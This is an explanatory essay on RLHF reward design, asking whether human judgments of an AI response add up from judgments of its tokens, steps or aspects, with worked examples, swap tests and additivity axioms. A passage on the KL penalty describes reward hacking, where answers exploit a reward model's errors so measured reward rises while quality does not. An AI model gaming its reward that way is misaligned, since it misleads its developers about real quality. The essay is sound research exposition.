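# Are human judgments of a response decomposable into judgments of its parts?

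## How human judgments become rewards for parts of a response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their output. Usually, people compare answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. People mostly give one opinion of a whole answer. But a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many recent training methods score tokens, sentences, reasoning steps or checklist items separately and then add up the scores. Adding them makes sense to the extent that a person's opinion of a whole answer behaves like a sum of opinions about its parts. Psychologists were studying how people combine separate impressions long before anyone trained a language model, and they considered other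 possibilities besides simple addition.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was developed because nobody knows how to write a reward formula for most of what people want from a machine. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a formula, since it lets a system try things and strengthens whatever earns a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's preferences between behaviours. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues became the usual reference for the modern form, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for language models in 2022.

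### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair of answers from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The training example consists of the question, the two answers and a label marking GPT-4's as the winner. It doesn't show whether GPT-4's answer won because of the correct name, the advice to check sources or the fuller tone.

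Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, distinguishes ratings, where a rater scores one answer on a scale such as 1 to 5, from rankings, where a rater compares answers with one another. Developers mostly train on rankings. Raters often mark how strong their preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties, but developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which answer won. The winning answer need not be good, only better than the others shown. Some products instead collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer. In a conversation of several turns, raters normally judge only the answer to the final prompt.

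Collecting human judgments is expensive. Lambert gives an example of a smaller data contract that costs about half a million dollars. Many teams now use AI raters instead of people, though the leading developers do not publish the proportions. Rating six sentences separately takes six judgments instead of one, so expense is probably part of the reason for collecting a single judgment of the whole response and working out the values of the sentences afterwards.

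To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so a rater should pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises this to 95, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1, so comparisons can reveal the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

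A reward model produces these scores. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that yields a single number. They then train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. In the example above, this penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and the less probable choice also changes the two scores more. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, treats the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, used because it gives a simple loss.

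Nothing so far requires a judgment to have parts. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues write out, the score is a weighted sum of features of the question and answer taken together (4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). The network can compute these features after reading the whole answer, so one of them might well depend on whether the last sentence contradicts the first. A reward model for whole answers can therefore, at least in principle, fit a judgment in which the parts interact.

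### From a score to a training signal

With a reward model in hand, developers let the language model write answers and adjust it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and τ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Developers include this term because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters. Without some restraint, training tends to lead to reward hacking, in which answers exploit the reward model's errors and the measured reward rises while actual quality stays flat or falls.

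For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm for this, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO then applies that number to every token of the solution. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that when a solution sets up the problem correctly but makes a mistake in its last step, GRPO penalizes the correct steps as much as the wrong one.

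This matters more for longer responses. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical answer in the RLHF work of 2022 and 2023 at about 500 tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. AI agents work through a task by running code, browsing or calling other tools, and in one reported set-up for fixing software they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A mistaken tool call at turn 3 can then cause dozens of sensible later actions to receive the same penalty.

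A reward that arrives only at the end of a response, like all of those above, is called sparse, and one that arrives along the way is called dense. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes standard RLHF as sparse, because the reward model scores only the completed text. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response caused its overall score.

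With sparse reward, errors in crediting individual steps tend to average out over enough samples, since good steps appear more often in solutions that succeed. But this can take a great many samples, so the signal is weak more than wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the situation to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out only who won each game and has to guess which moves were responsible. In the same post's arithmetic example, a model that answers 21 learns that the answer is wrong, but not whether it mixed up the order of operations or miscalculated. Sparse reward is even less informative on hard problems, where every attempt may fail. When all the solutions in a group score zero, GRPO has no differences in score to use and, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, learning stalls. A reward for getting closer to the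 answer could help there. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tries this in one task by scoring an output on how few edits separate it from the target.

### What finer scores have delivered

So developers have good reasons to want a score for each token, step or sentence. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models in papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Some learn from human labels on individual steps, others estimate each step's effect on the final result, and others use a formula to spread the whole answer's score over its tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the fair criticism that most researchers in this area pursue increasingly dense scores and seldom ask what size of part is meaningful to score.

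Singh and colleagues split each mathematical solution into six segments and rewarded each segment by how much it changed the chance of a correct answer, which they estimated by sampling continuations from each cut. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method scored 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated. The method finished 14.3 points behind GRPO with equal tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. In separate runs with other settings, it had no advantage even at equal updates. These were small models on competition mathematics, and most of the deficit comes from the computation needed to score the segments, so a scoring method that needs less computation might do better.

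Some evidence suggests that scoring each token can make training more efficient. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model grades each token a weaker model writes by how likely the stronger model would have been to write it there. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team showing that this method reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME problems in 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% in 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning. However, these grades measure agreement with the stronger model, so they reflect human approval only as far as people would approve of what that model writes.

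*ACE-SQL* (2026) reports a failure that relates more closely to the concern with parts and wholes. The system turns questions into database queries, and one component chooses which columns of the database a query needs. A reward for choosing exactly the right set improved that component by 2.7 points. A dense reward, which gave partial credit for a partly right set, improved it by only 0.8 and left the full system 1.5 points worse than before this training. The paper suggests that partial credit favoured choices that were individually reasonable but incomplete as a set. That seems plausible, because a query that needs four columns generally fails with three, so three-quarters of the credit is far too much. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same problem in older work on game-playing agents, some of which collected intermediate rewards without achieving the goal.

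Even with unlimited computing power, it would not be obvious which parts of a response deserve the credit. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The model treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher model penalized the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from everything before it. A person marking the same solution line by line might well mark the last line wrong instead. Zhang proposes defining a step's credit by returning to the situation just before it, replacing it with an alternative, and measuring how much the final reward changes on average. The result depends on which alternative is chosen and how the model continues afterwards. Zhang also warns against using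 "credit" to mean both a step's causal effect and its mere plausibility.

### Two kinds of part

A "part" of a response can be either a segment or an aspect. Segments are pieces of the response that follow one another in sequence, such as tokens, sentences, reasoning steps or turns of a conversation. GPT-4's answer about South Africa has two sentences, one that names Ramaphosa and one that advises the user to check. Aspects are qualities that a rater can judge separately without dividing the text, such as accuracy, clarity, brevity, or openness about what the model may not know. A rubric is a written list of aspects with instructions for scoring them. A part judgment is a rating of one segment or one aspect, and an overall judgment is a rating of the whole answer or a preference for it over another answer.

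An aspect of a response can depend on several segments, and a segment can affect several aspects. The accuracy of GPT-4's answer depends almost entirely on the first sentence. The answer's openness about GPT-4's limits depends on both sentences, because the first begins with the remark about the last update. Brevity is a property of the two sentences together, so a rater who saw them one at a time could not judge it.

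If one word changes so that the first sentence names Zuma, the second sentence's advice to check recent sources becomes the most useful part of the answer, even though its wording is the same. That advice was close to padding when the name was right. A score for the second sentence that depends only on the question and the sentence itself would be the same in both cases.

### Where the sum comes in

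Reinforcement learning adds rewards together by default. Its standard objective, as Liu and colleagues give it, is the expected total of the rewards collected along the way, with later rewards possibly counting for less. When there is only one reward, given at the end, the total has a single term and implies nothing about how people combine the parts into an overall judgment. When developers give a reward for every sentence, the same objective scores the response by the sum of those rewards. Developers who use rubrics often also add up points for separate aspects of a response.

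Rewards for parts of a response can sometimes be added up without harm. In the scheme that Singh and colleagues tested, each stretch of a solution earns the change in the estimated chance of success between its start and its end. These changes add up to the difference between the final result and the estimated chance at the outset, but each one depends on everything written before it. Addition is riskier when a learner values each part on its own, or splits a rater's overall judgment into fixed amounts.

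How serious that risk is depends on whether a person's overall judgment of a response is at least close to a sum of values for its parts, with each part keeping the same value whatever surrounds it. If it isn't, a system that learns from the sum will learn to satisfy preferences slightly different from the real rater's. Prefix bias, which Lambert lists among the known faults of preference data, suggests it may not be. The beginning of an answer has a disproportionate influence on which answer wins, so the same sentence may be worth more at the top of a response than further down.

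## What it means for a judgment to be decomposable

People mean several things when they call a judgment of a response decomposable. They may mean only that some set of numbers for the parts adds up to the overall score, which needs no evidence because such numbers always exist. They may mean that each part has the same value whatever surrounds it. They may mean that a rule other than addition, such as taking the lowest part score, recovers the overall score from the part scores, or that a weighted sum of the part scores predicts it fairly well across many responses. Or they may mean that the rater judges the parts one at a time and then combines the results. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

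### A sum that always exists

Take a response y that consists of n segments, and let R be the overall score a rater gave it. Now assign a number V to each beginning of the response: the first segment alone, the first two segments together, and so on. These numbers can be anything, as long as V is zero for the empty response and equals R for the complete one. Writing y₁:ₖ for the first k segments, we get

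$$R(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[V(y_{1:k})-V(y_{1:k-1})\big]$$

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and only R remains.

Suppose a rater gives a three-sentence answer 7 out of 10. Setting V to 3 after the first sentence and 5 after the second gives the sentences 3, 2 and 2 points. Setting V to 100 and then −50 gives them 100, −150 and 57 points. Both sets add up to 7, and so do infinitely many others. The points would add up to the rating even if the rater had picked the 7 by rolling a die, so the fact that they do isn't evidence about how people judge.

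Some choices of V are more sensible than others. Singh and colleagues in effect set it to the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer. *Turns Matter* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that watches a video as it plays and keeps deciding whether to speak or stay silent. The paper sets V at each moment to the score the whole session would have received if the assistant had said nothing more. The differences add up exactly to the gap between the session's score and the score for total silence, and each decision gets credit for the differences from that point onward.

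The shares add up exactly here even though the scoring formula is not additive. The formula includes a penalty equal to twice the fraction of replies that repeat earlier information. Suppose the first reply is useful and the second repeats it. The fraction is then one half, the penalty is 1, and the second reply's share is −1. If a third reply contains something new but adds nothing to the quality score, the fraction falls to one third and the penalty to 0.67, so the third reply's share is +0.33. Without the earlier repetition, its share would have been zero. The shares therefore don't measure what each reply is worth by itself.

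*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) shows how little summing sentence scores may add. Each sentence's score is the reward model's output after the sentence minus its output before it. If all sentences count equally, the total is the score of the whole response minus the score of the bare prompt. The prompt's score cancels when one answer's total is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, which leaves an ordinary reward model for whole responses. To avoid this, the paper adds learned weights for the sentences.

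Comparisons between whole answers also don't determine the values of the parts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO still implies a reward for each token, which depends on everything written so far. Adding Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token) to every token's reward, where Φ is any function of the text so far that equals zero once the answer is complete, changes the individual rewards but not the preferences between answers to the same prompt.

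A method can still arrive at useful token values. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. A model that had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries gave markedly different rewards to the false details, while the other tokens' rewards barely changed. This is promising for credit assignment, although it rests on visual inspection of examples. It doesn't show that the people who compared the summaries had added up token values, because infinitely many other sets of token rewards fit the same comparisons.

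The theory of reinforcement learning contains the same trivial sum. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what preferences must be like for this to be true. They begin with four standard conditions of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

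- a person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good;
- the comparisons never run in circles;
- mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference between them;
- for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, which gives each complete history a number. Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for a step t after a history h as u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the hypothesis holds "trivially". But computing the reward may require remembering everything that has happened, which a limited machine may not be able to do. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) encounters this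 problem in practice. It takes differences between scores for stretches of an agent's behaviour, finds that they still depend on the history, and then defines a separate reward for each step.

The claim that a judgment is decomposable is informative only if we limit what each term may depend on. The strictest limit in common use requires a context-free part reward, computed from only the prompt and that part. Existing reward models differ in how close they come to meeting this limit.

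### Swapping the opening

An additive judgment is one that equals a sum of part values, each independent of the other parts. If a judgment is additive, replacing one part must change the overall score by the same amount whatever the other parts are. To test this, a researcher can write two openings, A and B, and two closings, X and Y, and collect ratings of all four combinations. Additivity requires

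$$R(A,X)-R(B,X)=R(A,Y)-R(B,Y)$$

The table gives made-up ratings from three raters who combine part values in different ways. One rater adds the part values, with the openings valued at 5 and 2 and the closings at 3 and 1. Another multiplies them, with the openings valued at 4 and 2 and the closings at 2 and 1. The third reports the minimum, with the openings valued at 8 and 5 and the closings at 9 and 3.

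| Rule | A, X | B, X | A, Y | B, Y | A instead of B, before X | A instead of B, before Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| Product | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | +4 | +2 |
| Minimum | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | +3 | 0 |

For the adding rater, the better opening raises the score by 3 points with either closing. For the multiplying rater, it raises the score twice as much with the better closing as with the worse one. The rater who takes the minimum gives no credit for the better opening when the closing is bad. Psychologists use the same design on people and call it an interaction when the effect of one part depends on the other. Real ratings vary from rater to rater, so a researcher would compare averages over many ratings. Passing this test once gives only limited support for additivity, which has to hold for every opening and closing, not just the four combinations tested.

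Decomposability may fail more drastically for the answer about South Africa's president. Suppose a rater gives 8 to an answer that names only Cyril Ramaphosa, and 7.5 to one that also advises the user to check recent sources. The same rater gives 1 to an answer that names only Jacob Zuma, and 3 to one that adds the advice. The advice lowers the score by half a point when the name is Ramaphosa and raises it by two points when the name is Zuma, so no single value for that sentence can be right in both answers.

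### What a change of scale can repair

A failed swap test doesn't always refute additivity, because the failure may come from the rating scale. The step from 8 to 9 may not mean as much to a rater as the step from 3 to 4. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but going at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Speed and travel time put the drives in the same order, but equal increases in speed don't save equal amounts of time.

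Rescaling can turn the multiplying rater's scores into sums of part values. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so taking logarithms to base 2 turns that rater's scores of 8, 4, 4 and 2 into 3, 2, 2 and 1. The better opening now adds exactly 1 with either closing. This works only if every part value is positive. Zero has no logarithm, and if one part scores zero, the product is zero whatever the other parts score, which no sum of finite part values can reproduce.

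With the minimum, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make the better opening have the same effect before both closings. Any such scale keeps 8 above 5, so the effect before closing X stays positive, and it gives the two scores of 3 the same value, so the effect before closing Y stays zero. Rescaling also fails for the rater who judged the South Africa answers, because the advice makes one answer worse and the other better, and a new scale with the same order can't reverse either change.

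Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore sort interactions by whether the lines cross or touch on a graph of the four averages. If the lines do neither, no matter which part is on the horizontal axis, some change of scale can remove the interaction. If they cross, no change of scale can remove it. If they only touch, as they do when the overall judgment is the minimum of the part judgments, the interaction is "borderline nonremovable". In theory, rescaling can't remove it, but a researcher would have to show that one effect is exactly zero, and a small effect is easy to miss. A rating scale that stops at 1 can also make two bad answers look equally bad when the rater would have rated one of them lower.

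This is a serious problem for interpreting psychological evidence. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. When they gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and researchers, only four recognized a removable interaction as removable. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that any judgment with an additive representation also has non-additive ones, which a change of scale produces. A judgment that passes the swap test on one scale may therefore fail it on another.

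In preference data, parts of an answer can appear to interact even when their effects on its score simply add up. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a sentence that adds one point to an answer's hidden score raises its chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 73%. If the answer is already three points ahead, the same sentence raises its chance only from 95% to 98%. The sentence adds the same amount to the score both times, but the unequal changes in win rate look like an interaction. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about the chance that people call a statement true. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the hidden score is therefore the relevant scale for testing additivity in a reward model of this kind.

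Larger experiments can test additivity without settling on a scale. Suppose three openings are worth a, b and c, three closings are worth x, y and z, and judgments are additive. Then a rater who prefers a + y to b + x, and b + z to c + y, must also prefer a + z to c + x, because adding the first two inequalities and cancelling b and y gives the third. If the rater doesn't, no order-preserving change of scale can make the judgments additive. Two openings and two closings provide too few combinations for this check.

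### An axiom for sequences

Another way round the problem of scale is to ask people about gambles. A person who prefers answer A to answer B hasn't told us by how much, but a choice between a coin flip and a sure thing can reveal it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use such choices to say exactly when a sum of rewards can represent a person's preferences over sequences. They assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and add an axiom they call additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two beginnings that lead to the same state, let L and M be possible continuations from there, and let N and K be any other prospects. For every probability p, the axiom requires

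$$p(\tau_1 L)+(1-p)N \succsim p(\tau_1 M)+(1-p)K \iff p(\tau_2 L)+(1-p)N \succsim p(\tau_2 M)+(1-p)K$$

The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as", and the plus signs indicate that prospects are mixed by their probabilities. The formula means that replacing one beginning with another on both sides never changes which gamble is better.

Suppose a strong closing is worth 4 and a weak one 2, and a vague opening has no value itself but halves the value of the closing that follows, perhaps because readers stop paying attention. The strong closing is still better after this opening, 2 to 1. Now suppose the rater must choose between two coin flips. The first gives the strong closing on heads and something worth 0 on tails. The second gives the weak closing on heads and something worth 1.5 on tails. The opening doesn't affect the value of the tails outcomes. After a neutral opening, the first flip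 is better, with an average of 2 against 1.75. After the vague opening, it is worse, with an average of 1 against 1.25. This violates the axiom because the opening changes how much better the strong closing is, even though the rater still prefers it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions if and only if each step can be assigned a reward such that the utility of a sequence is the sum of its steps' rewards. They note that the axiom implies that when some parts of a sequence are fixed, one can ignore them and improve each remaining part independently. For example, an editor could polish the closing of an answer without reading the opening. But they warn that preferences can have this property and still not be additive.

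They also consider a weaker axiom, memorylessness, which requires only that the ranking of continuations doesn't depend on how the sequence began. The rater with the vague opening satisfies it. Under this axiom, each step has a reward and a multiplier that scales everything that comes later. Bowling and colleagues reach a similar formula, with multipliers between 0 and 1 that act as discounts. They show that the additivity axiom corresponds to a discount factor of 1.

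What the axiom rules out depends on how "state" is defined. Rafailov and colleagues, like most people who apply this theory to language models, let the state contain every token so far. Two different openings for the same prompt then never lead to the same state, so for complete answers to one prompt the axiom compares each opening only with itself and rules out nothing. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a lemma that leads to the same conclusion. It shows that the whole-sequence reward splits into step rewards if a policy that depends only on the current state can make better sequences exponentially more likely, in exact proportion to the exponential of their reward. When the state is the entire text so far, a policy can produce any distribution over texts, so this condition is always met.

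A state can record some of what came before without recording all of it. In the South Africa example, recording only whether the answer has named the right president is enough to restore the sum, with the advice worth −0.5 in one state and +2 in the other. Bowling and colleagues note that enlarging the state also resolves two violations of their axiom, one of them a goal that penalizes variation in the total reward. The more the state records, the easier it is to find a sum that fits, and the less we learn from the fact that one exists.

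A judgment of the whole path can still be additive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess and tennis, where only the final result matters, with gymnastics and diving, where the entire performance does. A gymnastics judge has to watch everything, but could still add up separate marks for each element. When only the final result matters, the judgment is also additive in their sense, since each step's reward can be the change in how good the current position is.

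### Four responses under four rules

An aggregation rule is a function that turns part scores into one overall score. Suppose four responses, P, Q, R and S, have four parts each, and a rater scores every part out of 10. Four rules then give these overall scores:

| Response | Part scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Mean of highest and last |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
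| Q | 10, 10, 10, 1 | 31 | 7.75 | 1 | 5.5 |
| R | 9, 5, 5, 5 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| S | 5, 5, 5, 9 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Response Q ranks first under the sum and the average, and last under the other two rules. If the parts are steps in a proof and the score of 1 marks a fatal error, last place seems right. First place seems right if they are four independent restaurant tips, because the user can ignore the bad one. R and S have the same scores in a different order, and only the mean of the highest and last scores differs between them.

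Every response here has four parts, so the average is always a quarter of the sum. When responses vary in length, the two can move in opposite directions. Adding a fifth part worth 5 to P raises the sum to 29 but lowers the average to 5.8, because each part's contribution to the average depends on how many parts there are. *Stop Summation* (2025) objects to summed step rewards partly because totals grow with the number of steps, and uses a minimum instead.

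The minimum is a conjunctive rule, meaning that a low part lowers the whole and good parts can't make up for it. A rater who ranks Q below P isn't necessarily using such a rule, because part values need not equal the scores the rater writes down. If each part's value is the logarithm of its score to base 10, a 10 is worth 1, a 6 is worth about 0.78 and a 1 is worth 0. Q then totals 3 and P totals 3.11, so an additive rater can also rank Q below P. Preferring S to R doesn't refute additivity either, since a rater who counts the last part twice gives R 29 and S 33.

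The swap test can separate these cases. If the first part rises from 5 to 9 while the two middle parts stay at 5, the mean of the highest and last parts rises from 5 to 7 when the last part is 5, but stays at 9 when the last part is 9. This rule is configural, meaning the weight of one part depends on the other parts. As with the minimum, no change of scale can make it additive. For the rater who counts the last part twice, the same improvement raises the judgment by 4 points whether the last part is 5 or 9.

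### Good predictions and actual reasoning

A sum can also predict a judgment well when the rater uses a different rule, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the judgment is additive. Suppose a response has two parts whose scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and the rater always reports the lower score. The best linear formula for predicting the rating is half the sum of the scores, minus 1.67. It accounts for three quarters of the variation in the overall ratings, which most social scientists would consider an excellent fit. Yet it predicts 3.3 for a response whose parts score 10 and 0, when the rater gives 0. The fit improves if good parts tend to come with other good parts, as they probably do in real writing, because responses with one excellent part and one terrible part become rare.

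It may still be worth assuming that the values of the parts add up to approximately the value of the whole. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) explicitly assumes that step rewards add up to roughly the score of a whole episode. According to the paper, a learner without some structural assumption might in the worst case have to try every possible sequence. If an answer has ten sentences and each could take ten forms, there are ten billion possible answers, but under this assumption there are only a hundred sentence values to learn.

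None of these formulas describes what goes on in the rater's head. Someone who marks every step of a proof and reports the lowest mark judges by parts, but the resulting scores fail the swap test. Someone else may read straight through and report a general impression, yet give scores that happen to pass it. The sentence-level reward model is motivated by the claim that people usually evaluate an essay piece by piece and then combine the evaluations into an overall score. The paper offers no evidence for this. It may well be true of a teacher with a marking scheme, but it seems much less certain for someone choosing between two chatbot answers in half a minute.

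## What token-, step- and criterion-level reward models assume

Anyone who designs a reward for parts of a response has to decide what each part's score can depend on and how to combine the scores. If each score can depend on everything written so far, adding them up usually assumes nothing about how people judge, since a telescoping sum can match any verdict. If the scores depend on less than that, or can only vary within a narrow range, the rule for combining them makes an assumption about how raters judge that could be false.

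### Summing rewards over a stretch of behaviour

The classic design comes from work on robots and game-playing agents. It gives every step a reward and puts the total for a stretch of behaviour, called the partial return, into the Bradley–Terry formula. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues write down for language models, a_t is the token at position t and s_t is the state before it, meaning the prompt and all earlier tokens:

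$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\big)}$$

If the tokens in response A have rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 and those in response B have rewards of 0.9 and −0.4, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time.

A robot's state is often something like the positions and speeds of its joints, which leaves out how it got there. Summing rewards over steps then assumes that raters value a step the same whether the movement before it was graceful or clumsy. A language model's state contains the entire text so far, so a sum of step rewards can match any scoring of whole responses.

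Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, formally assume that any reward for a response is the sum of rewards for its tokens. They call this assumption mild and widely used, which is fair, but their method also depends on the individual token scores, which the sum doesn't determine. They score every token with a small model trained by DPO, then train a larger model on only about 30% of the tokens, the highest-scoring ones in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring ones in rejected responses. The method beat its competitors on three benchmarks, so the particular scores that DPO produces seem to be useful for choosing tokens.

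### The token rewards inside DPO

DPO's implicit reward for a token compares its probability under the trained model π with its probability under the reference model π_ref:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The constant β sets the scale: a token gets a reward of 0.69β if training has doubled its probability and −0.69β if training has halved it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token rewards add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole response. This follows from the rules of probability, so no finding about raters could contradict it.

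The individual rewards are harder to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues show that at the optimum each one equals the token's own reward plus V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is the expected value of the rest of the response. A token therefore gets credit in advance for what it makes likely. In the answer about South Africa's president, "Cyril" would probably get most of the credit for the correct name, because "Ramaphosa" follows almost automatically, but a person would be unlikely to say that the first name was the valuable part.

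Developers can also train a reward model to produce scores of this kind. They normally train it only on its output at the last token, and its outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether such a model could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. A standard 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 was right 51% of the time. Nikulkov then trained the model to predict the final score at every token by adding two penalties, one for outputs that differ from the final score and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to 85%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 92.5%. When a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the predicted score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered afterwards.

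The changes in score from one token to the next add up to the final score however people judge, because the intermediate scores cancel. Nikulkov warns that the score of an unfinished response reflects its expected outcome rather than its intrinsic quality. That score also depends on who finishes the response, since a good writer can make up for a poor opening.

### Why some designers average

When every part reward is positive, a sum favours longer responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, restrict token rewards to between 0 and 1. Under a sum, a 100-token summary with 0.5 per token scores 50 and beats a 60-token summary with 0.8 per token, which scores 48. The paper observes that summing suits robots trained to stand or walk for as long as possible, but a longer summary isn't necessarily a better one. It therefore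 tries the average, and also a "soft" maximum and minimum, which are meant to give the best or worst token the most influence:

$$\mathrm{softmax}=\beta\log\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{r_t/\beta}\qquad \mathrm{softmin}=-\beta\log\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{-r_t/\beta}$$

Here β controls how soft the rule is, and the paper multiplies the results by the average length of the texts being compared. The soft maximum favours long texts and the soft minimum favours short ones, although the paper treats the soft minimum as free of the length problem. If all T tokens have the same reward r, the soft maximum is r + β log T and the soft minimum is r − β log T. With the paper's setting of β = 2, doubling the length raises the soft maximum by 1.39 and lowers the soft minimum by the same amount, which is more than the full range of a token's reward.

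On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, training with the average scored highest, at 38.17 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The soft minimum scored 38.01, the sum 37.93 and the soft maximum 37.26. The gap between the average and the sum is small, though about three times the larger of their run-to-run variations. For five-token prompts that help another model classify text, the soft maximum scored slightly higher than the sum on two of three datasets, perhaps because one keyword can account for most of a prompt's effect. But the preferences in these experiments came from automatic metrics, so the results are weak evidence about which rule describes human judgments.

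Averaging restricted token rewards assumes that a mistake in the last few words has little effect on a rater's judgment. In a 100-token response, changing one token's reward can move the average by at most 0.01. A wrong name early on can still ruin the score, because the model may also give lower rewards to every token that follows. The same mistake in the last few words can lower the score only slightly, even if a human rater would reject the answer because of it.

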